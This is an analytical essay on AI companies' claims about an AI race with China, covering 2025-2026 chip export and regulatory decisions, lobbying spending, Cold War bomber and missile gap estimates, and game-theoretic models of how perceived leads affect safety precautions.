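OpenAI seemed at first to have won the financial help it had requested. One of the orders Trump signed on 23 July 2025, on data center permits, directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large projects. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and commitments to buy a project's output. OpenAI had asked for several of these in March, after the administration had proposed them.

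The limits of what the companies could get became clear in November. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for the company's enormous purchases of chips, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" because other American companies could replace any that failed. By that reasoning, even if America needs to beat China, as the companies argue, it doesn't need to save any particular one of its five strong developers.

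The companies also benefited from the tax law of July 2025, which let businesses deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they bought it. Manufacturers and many other industries had wanted this for years, so its passage is very weak evidence of AI companies' influence. The plan's other financial support was for exports, with bodies such as the Export-Import Bank directed to help sell complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad.

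### Chips: two companies and one race

Chip exports are the best test of the race narrative because Anthropic and Nvidia used that narrative to argue for opposite policies. Both wanted to keep America ahead, Anthropic by denying China advanced chips and Nvidia by having as much of the world as possible build on American technology, which in practice meant buying from Nvidia. An official who fully accepted the race narrative still had to choose between the two policies.

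Anthropic and Nvidia also disagreed about the evidence for chip smuggling. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bellies and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

| Date | Decision | Whose position it favored |
|---|---|---|
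| April 2025 | Government requires licenses to sell the H20 to China | Anthropic's |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department scraps the AI diffusion rule | Nvidia's |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Nvidia's |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 | Nvidia's |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department writes the H200 policy into its rules | Nvidia's |
| January 2026 | House committee votes to restrict chip sales | Anthropic's |

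The government began requiring export licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip only a month after Anthropic asked for controls on it, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the licensed sales.

Anthropic objected to the reversal in its response to the Action Plan. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but argued that no Chinese chip could move data in and out of memory as quickly. That speed limits how much work a reasoning model can do on each question, so the H20 would fill a gap that China could not fill itself. The Action Plan agreed with Anthropic in general terms, calling for the government to deny adversaries advanced computing power, use location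 checks to catch smuggled chips, and control more parts for chipmaking equipment. But it did not restore the restriction on the H20.

Huang also made threat assessments. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, then issued a statement saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". Independent measurements put the gap at months. Describing China as a very close rival helps a chip seller in a different way than it helps Anthropic, because export controls look pointless if China can nearly match American technology without American chips.

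On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department carried out the policy on 13 January, when it stopped presuming that it would deny such licenses and promised to judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) said the sales were intended "to strengthen national security". Some House members feared the policy would weaken the American lead, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026).

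The government collected its share through a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The administration may have taxed the chips on arrival because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The July reversal is the strongest evidence of a company's influence in this comparison, because the government changed an existing policy days after the company's chief executive met the president. But there are other good explanations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a trade deal for Chinese rare earth magnets, which American factories needed. The government also gained revenue. And Sacks already thought that Chinese AI should run on American chips, so Huang may have mostly strengthened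 one side of an argument inside the White House, as Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying would predict.

### Congress and the chip sellers

Congress was more sympathetic to Anthropic's position. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. Nvidia may have changed some votes, but its influence can't be separated from the president's.

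After the H200 announcement, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed treating chip sales more like arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that his AI OVERWATCH Act would require the government to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 were sold to adversaries. His committee approved a version by 42 to 2 in January. Crosley's *The H200 Paradox* (2026), written for a company that sells data center services, reported that this version would also have banned sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years. It added that about 400,000 H200s were approved but unshipped in February because the State Department had blocked them.

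On 3 December 2026 Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. "America must win the global AI competition," he said in his prepared *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), and he again argued for building the world's AI on American technology. Senators cited the same competition in criticizing him. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him.

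Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. But according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Because this admission was against his interest, it strongly supports Anthropic's claim that smuggling happens, though it doesn't show how much. In 2025, Anthropic was more accurate about smuggling than Nvidia was, but Nvidia got the more favorable policy.

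The hearing also revealed how much support Huang had at the top of the government. Trump had called him twice while Huang was briefly away from his job, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### The order Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed an AI security order, citing the race with China. Reporters soon named three people who had pressed him to postpone it: Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised the president.

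All three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, when he was due to sign the order, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's unnamed sources said that the three and others had persuaded the White House to call off the signing, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Fortune (2026) also described a last-minute campaign led by Sacks. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressuring the administration. Meta did not immediately respond to Axios.

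There is therefore better evidence that the calls happened than of what anyone said in them. According to Fortune, Sacks believes America is in a potentially existential race with China, so he may well have made that argument. But two of Axios' sources pointed to objections that had little to do with beating China. One said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Another questioned why the Treasury would have a leading role in fixing security flaws, and whether companies could still share models with allied governments during a review.

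The industry was also divided, because OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor. If the callers hoped to stop it, they only delayed it by 12 days. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. One difference that may have mattered to the callers was how long before release companies could share a model with the government. The limit was 90 days in a draft described by Axios and 30 days in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). No public evidence shows who asked for the change.

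### Anthropic's draft and three stronger bills

Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but the proposals had moved away from what most of the companies wanted in 2025. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have preempted certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, they and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

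The administration still preferred agreements with companies. Vance defended that approach on 29 September, when the White House announced an industry accord and an order on "super intelligence", according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. It also required the Commerce Department to convince a federal court before blocking a dangerous model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court was required to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer,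 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Both texts would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim credited Anthropic's text with better provisions on company security and on models that escape their developers' control. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

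Anthropic had said in July 2025 that it wanted a single national standard, and that it opposed blocking state laws only if Congress failed to act, so its support for preemption was not a complete reversal. The weak enforcement is harder to reconcile with its earlier support for mandatory testing. The company had a legitimate reason to want judges involved, because in June a government letter had forced its best models off the market. But a law could give developers a quick appeal without requiring the government to win in court before stopping a dangerous release. Hashim's criticism is more credible because his publication's main funder has close links with Anthropic.

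By 4 December Congress had three tougher proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it would control models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent evaluators, no binding federal safety standards |
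| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representative Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability for some harms |

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which contradicts the idea that America must go as fast as it can. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it had one Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three proposals would preempt stronger state laws, so OpenAI, Google and Meta were further from their 2025 goal than when the House passed the moratorium.

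The White House had also become more demanding. Its new Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The totals below come from the companies' quarterly lobbying reports. They are rounded and cover every subject the companies lobbied on, which for Meta includes children's safety and privacy.

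| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $4.9 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $3.0 million |

Nvidia increased its lobbying spending more than sevenfold in the year it regained the right to sell the H20 and won the right to sell the H200. But Anthropic more than quadrupled its spending and both decisions went against it, and Meta spent more than twice as much as the other three companies combined without getting preemption. Companies also spend more when they are in trouble, so Nvidia's increase may have been a response to the April restriction as much as a cause of the July reversal.

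AI companies, executives and investors have given large sums to political groups. Filings with the Federal Election Commission show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a network of committees that opposes strict state AI laws and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

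Donors may get access that never appears in a policy document, so comparing gifts with outcomes can miss part of what the money buys. But the one clear request that came shortly after a large gift failed. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout about two months after the Brockmans' donation.

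## Earlier cases in which interested parties reported on a foreign threat

American officials relied on interested parties for information about foreign rivals long before AI companies began briefing them. In the 1950s the Air Force estimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had while asking for more of its own. In the 1980s American chipmakers wanted public money to compete with Japan, and a Pentagon advisory board warned that the military would soon depend on Japanese chips. In 2013 a company whose business was investigating computer break-ins accused the Chinese army of hacking. These cases are old enough to compare each warning with what people learned later, but three cases can't show how often such warnings are wrong, especially since historians remember the 1950s "missile gap" because it was a mistake.

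### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that many. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in Bird and Bird's collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that nobody has confirmed this.

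The analysts also estimated how many Bisons the Soviets' Moscow factory could make. They knew its floor space from German wartime photographs, and they assumed two shifts, steady gains in efficiency and eventually a second factory. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. American planners had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy their presumed targets. The forecast rested on what analysts already believed about Soviet aims, but its match with the planners' figure made it look reliable.

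A team of CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the mistake. The CIA had no authority to analyze foreign militaries, but it could study what the Soviets spent on theirs. The economists noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built bombers in batches of five rather than ten, as the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

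A large Soviet bomber fleet would have justified a large American one and given the Air Force a bigger share of the defense budget. The Army competed for the same money, and its intelligence branch sided with the economists. Kaplan writes that the economists had ambitions too, and that challenging the Air Force was a way into the most exciting work in intelligence.

In July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons. American forecasts were nearly accurate by 1958, and the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. But the Air Force had already benefited from the warning. The campaign for faster bomber production intensified after the air show, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The photographs later helped the White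 House refuse further requests for B-52 bombers.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviets announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October they used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik did not surprise Eisenhower. Ryan and Keeley point out in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the CIA had already published two estimates of when the Soviets could put a satellite in orbit.

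The agencies did much worse at predicting how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. In November 1957 they estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the old number.

By August 1958 American analysts had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing many more. Convair could expect to sell more missiles if the Soviets had more, and Symington was preparing to run for president. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, met them both and had an Air Force colonel investigate, but the colonel found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier knew from Convair's experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone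 could rely on it, so he concluded that the Soviets must have carried out more than six. But if a missile needed that many tests, detecting only six also suggested that the Soviets were nowhere near deploying hundreds of missiles.

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate set out separate forecasts.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs, August 1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
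| Air Force | About 200 | 700 |
| CIA | Between the other two | 400 |
| Army and Navy | About 50 | 200 |
| Launchers the Soviets had, by the CIA's later count | 4 | 91 |

The Army and Navy forecast the size of the Soviet missile force most accurately. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their low figures seriously, partly because a small Soviet force would leave more money for ships and troops. That suspicion of bias was reasonable, but it led these officials to dismiss the better forecast.

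Even the low forecasts were too high, so competition for money cannot explain the whole error. The agencies expected the Soviets to deploy the missile they were testing, but it proved too cumbersome to be a good weapon, and the Soviets mostly waited for the next model. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, forecast the Soviet ICBM force more accurately.

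American missile contractors helped correct the error. They told CIA analysts what it took to deploy missiles, and the analysts worked out that 500 Soviet ICBMs would require many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody could find signs of such an effort. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, maintained that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that a lack of evidence could not refute.

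The first fully successful satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about his missiles. On 21 September US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof did not come until late 1961, because Siberia was so large that missiles could have been almost anywhere.

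Eisenhower had doubted the gap from the start, but he would not tell Congress about the U-2 or about the radar in Turkey that monitored Soviet tests. Senators had to weigh his unexplained reassurances against alarming Air Force figures. Analysts at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, also relied on those figures after 1958. Some of them tested their conclusions against an attack by as few as 150 missiles and thought they were being cautious, not knowing that other agencies expected only 50. Their method was sound, but nearly all their data came from the Air Force, which was an interested party.

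Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet launches of 1957 Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. The buildup continued after the missile gap estimates were corrected, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the Air Force had wanted several thousand. The CIA admitted in *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It blamed public comparisons of what the Soviets might build with what America planned to build, and the impression the Soviet launches had made. The CIA was defending its own record, but the launches would have alarmed Americans even without lobbying.

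### Chips and Japan

The most influential warning about Japanese chips came in the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987). The Board, which advises the Pentagon, reasoned that American forces win through better technology, that this technology depends on chips, and that only companies with high sales can stay ahead in making chips. Because Japanese companies were winning those sales, the Board warned that the military would soon need foreign suppliers, though it acknowledged that the military's dependence on them was "modest today".

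The Board had solid evidence that American companies were losing ground. Their share of the market for DRAM, the most common memory chip, had fallen from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent in little more than a decade. Among companies that sold chips to others, the American share had dropped from almost 60 percent in 1975 to an estimated 45 percent or less in 1986, slightly behind Japan's. But when the Board included IBM and AT&T, which made chips for their own products, America still led Japan, 50 percent to 39 percent. The Board published both comparisons but emphasized the worse one, explaining that companies like IBM sold little to the military.

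The Board asked the Pentagon for about $200 million a year for a manufacturing consortium, as part of a program that would cost nearly $2 billion over five years. Tech Monitor reported that IBM was leading the drive for such a consortium. The Board expected the objection that this would subsidize commercial companies, and called that an unfortunate reason to refuse. It was more candid about the causes of the decline than an industry seeking only sympathy would have been. Japanese chipmakers had invested about 35 percent of sales in plant and equipment, compared with about 20 percent for their American competitors, and the Board wrote that changes in Japan's trade practices alone would not solve the problem.

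In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, McCarten agreed that relying on foreign electronics was dangerous but objected to the Pentagon acting as the industry's "white knight". According to *The Uncertain Lifeline* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon confirmed a newspaper report in 1988 that a single plant made all the high-purity silicon America bought for the chips in its missile guidance systems. America did depend on a foreign supplier, but the plant was in West Germany, 30 miles from the Czechoslovak border.

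Fourteen American companies formed the consortium, Sematech, in 1987. The government gave it about $100 million a year until 1996, half of what the Board had proposed. American companies overtook their Japanese competitors in world chip sales in 1993, and Sematech's supporters credited it with saving American makers of chipmaking equipment. But American companies had also moved from memory chips to more profitable processors, and South Korean companies were taking the memory business from Japan. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech had cut its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. This suggests that the consortium mostly spared them from duplicating each other's work, and they would have had good reason to pay for that themselves.

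The Board was right about the general danger but wrong about its source. It returned to the military's chip supply in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), and again in *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority*, after the pandemic had exposed fragile supply chains. By then, the factories that most worried U.S. officials were in Taiwan.

### A warning that proved sound

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American company that investigated computer break-ins, reported that hackers in Shanghai had stolen data from at least 141 organizations since 2006. It attributed the thefts to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant had an obvious interest in the claim, since its customers were companies worried about break-ins. At the end of that year a larger security company bought it for about $1 billion.

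China's defense ministry denied the accusation. Jeffrey Carr, an American security consultant, objected that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other countries. But Mandiant had published more than 3,000 technical details, such as web addresses the hackers used, so other companies could check their own networks for them. Fifteen months later, the US Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for hacking American companies. No court has tried them, and the US government had its own dispute with China, but it had sources that Mandiant lacked and was willing to name individuals.

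In September 2015 the American and Chinese governments agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The following year FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reported that Chinese break-ins had been falling sharply since 2014. That finding went against FireEye's commercial interests, which makes it more believable and lends some credibility to Mandiant's earlier warning.

### Why false warnings survive

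Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. A claim may go beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible. A speaker may assume the worst case on many largely unrelated questions. The speaker may also judge alarming evidence less strictly than reassuring evidence, or argue in a circle, as when the Bush administration used Saddam Hussein's supposed hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his hostility.

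The case for hidden Soviet missiles fails at least the third test, and some of the AI companies' statements come close to failing too. OpenAI cited the threat from China when discussing state law, copyright, electricity and finance, four largely separate issues, and the threat supported its request each time. Anthropic was more willing to believe Chinese complaints about export controls than Chinese dismissals of them.

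Kaufmann mainly asks why public debate did not correct the claims made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although people inside and outside the government had the information to refute nearly all of them. He gives five reasons. The administration changed the question from whether America could contain a regional dictator to whether a madman might attack it directly. It controlled the intelligence agencies and released the analyses it liked. Presidents carry great authority on foreign policy. The press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to push back. And the attacks of September 11 had created an atmosphere of crisis. Kaufmann considers the first four reasons permanent features of American politics. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) debated this explanation in *Selling the Market Short?*

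Kaufmann's account applies to an AI company only once the White House adopts the company's claims, because the company has no secret intelligence to release and lacks a president's authority. Even a president's authority has limits. During the missile gap debate, Eisenhower tried to calm the public and largely failed, partly because he kept his best evidence secret.

*Myths of Empire* (1991), by the political scientist Jack Snyder, explains why false warnings can persist even when no single group is powerful enough to impose them. Several groups each want one piece of an expansionist policy, so they trade support, and together they get more expansion than any of them would have chosen. In Germany before the First World War, the navy and heavy industry wanted a fleet, which antagonized Britain, while landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonized Russia. To win public support for their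 combined policies, such coalitions claim that rivals are dangerous and that expansion will make the country safer, and many of their members come to believe it. A chapter from the Cato Institute adds that the benefits of these policies go to a few groups while everyone shares the burden, so hardly anyone organizes against them.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Snyder when it compares the technology industry's lobbying to earlier exaggerations by groups with privileged information. The comparison fits the AI Action Plan well, which included faster permits for data centers, export help for chip sellers and freedom for open models, all in the name of beating China. It is a poor fit for the debate over chip exports to China, where Nvidia and Anthropic wanted opposite policies and so could not trade support.

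### What corrected the errors

Both Soviet scares ended because of new evidence from sources outside the interested party's control. The agencies took about three years to correct the bomber forecast and almost four to correct the missile forecast. Rival agencies found problems sooner but could not win the argument on their own. Proctor's team was convinced by 1957 that the bomber forecast was wrong, but the agencies dropped it only after Sputnik, when they had a new threat to replace it.

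The agencies lowered their missile estimate in September 1961. Four days later, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the claim of a missile gap, leaked the new figure in the *Washington Post*. If Congress had seen the Army and Navy forecasts a year earlier, senators would at least have known that the experts disagreed. By contrast, outsiders could start checking Mandiant's claim on the day it appeared, and it took only 15 months to gain official support.

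Both sides of the argument over chips had access to the same sales figures, but they still disagreed about what had caused the decline and whether a subsidy would reverse it.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Kaplan writes that in the late 1950s no American had ever seen a Soviet ICBM. By contrast, American and British testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. A mistake about a Chinese model that anyone can use is therefore unlikely to last four years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* also notes that AI development does not yet have the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

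AI is harder to measure than missiles in another way. Once analysts had clear photographs, they could count Soviet launchers and largely agree on the total, but analysts who could run DeepSeek's V4 themselves still disagreed about how far behind it was. Satellite photographs of a data center don't show what the models inside it can do. When officials assess unreleased Chinese models and Beijing's intentions, they are closer to where they were in 1957, before analysts could count Soviet launchers.

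AI developers resemble both the Air Force, which wanted to build what it was warning about, and Convair, which knew how to build it. Convair's kind of knowledge is more useful to officials. Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had a secret project to build AGI. Such a project would need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and few people can estimate those needs better than OpenAI's engineers. Intelligence agencies could then look for the chips and power plants themselves, much as CIA analysts looked for half a million construction workers.

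An AI developer's forecast can come true partly because of the developer's own work. Anthropic predicts very powerful AI by 2027 and is also trying to build it, and Chinese companies may then learn from the result through distillation. Convair, by contrast, could not give the Soviets more missiles by building the Atlas. An official who has learned from the missile gap to expect exaggeration could therefore underestimate what AI will do.

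Dismissing every company with something to sell would also be a mistake. In 1960, officials had good reason to distrust the Army and Navy, but those two services had the best forecast.

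## Whether exaggerated beliefs make the race between states more dangerous

American officials who overestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s mainly bought more weapons than they needed. Overestimating China's AI could do a different kind of harm, because a government that expects a rival to overtake it may skip safety work on a technology that could injure everyone. Game theorists have modeled how the fear of losing lowers safety. Judging whether China would respond by racing too requires looking at what people in Beijing have said and done.

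### How a smaller lead lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

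A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ to overtake, so it could expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worth the risk if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

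With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues assume the teams are right about the lead. Suppose instead that the leader acts on a false estimate of it, while the laggard knows the truth and can predict the leader's choice.

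| Real lead | Lead the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Laggard | About 40% |

A leader that underestimates its lead triples the risk of disaster and gains nothing, since it would have won anyway. This is the harm that critics of the companies fear. A leader that overestimates its lead loses the race, because the laggard can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6. An official whose job is to win will understandably prefer to err toward alarm. But people in other countries are better off when the leader overestimates its lead than when it judges the same lead correctly, because the risk of disaster is about 40 percent instead of 60.

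The race narrative could also lower safety without changing anyone's estimate of the lead. If officials come to see a Chinese success as no better than a catastrophe, enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. A leader that is 0.4 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same level it would choose if enmity had stayed at 0.5 and its lead had halved.

### When accurate information makes a race riskier

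Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less. They drew each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. A wide range means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
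| Only its own | 56% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. A weak team rarely wins unless the other team is weak too, and the chance that both are weak falls quickly as the range of capabilities widens. A leader that knows both teams' capabilities takes risks when the other team is close behind. The chance of a close race also falls as the range widens, but more slowly.

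In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a state's chance of winning depends on the gap between the states' scores and on a number, m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20.

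More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, since states may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut corners on safety. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

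Nobody has measured m for AI. According to the race narrative, m is very high, because even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. If that is right, a company could make the race more dangerous by accurately telling officials that a rival is close. If progress depends more on luck, or if it takes years to put a new model to use, accurate reports should mostly calm people down. The case for publishing measurements of the capability gap is therefore strongest when the gap is large or the narrative is wrong.

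Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust rivals need to reach an agreement, which is the best way to avoid the grim results of their model.

The history of the atomic bomb only partly supports the theory. An overestimate of Germany helped start the American program. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. American scientists in a hurry also accepted a risk to the whole world when they tested the first bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, had feared that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had made this look improbable, but the worry lasted until the test.

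Their account of the missile gap fits less well. Khrushchev hoped boasting about his missiles would make the Americans give up, but they built faster. Although some of the missiles had been ordered earlier, the Americans also kept building after they learned in 1961 that they were ahead by 40 missiles to four. Building too many missiles is also a different mistake from building an unsafe one.

### What the models leave out

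Neither model includes anyone like a frontier developer briefing an official. Both treat each state or team as a single decision-maker that either knows a capability or doesn't, with no one inside it who profits from a wrong answer. To apply these models to the case against the companies, an analyst has to add the lobbying models discussed earlier, in which a sensible official discounts a biased adviser's claims. The false alarm in the table above occurs only if the official discounts those claims too little.

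The models also assume that whoever estimates the lead chooses the level of safety. In the United States, companies do most of the safety work on their own AI systems, while officials decide what rules to impose. A company that exaggerates China's progress could persuade officials to drop a costly rule while knowing that it has time to be careful. If it stayed careful, the officials' false belief would do little damage. But its competitors would be free of the rule too, and a cautious company could lose customers to a reckless one.

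A larger lead isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a lagging state waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the same research as finding that a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants might give American developers time for safety work, but China might take more chances if it regarded defeat as intolerable.

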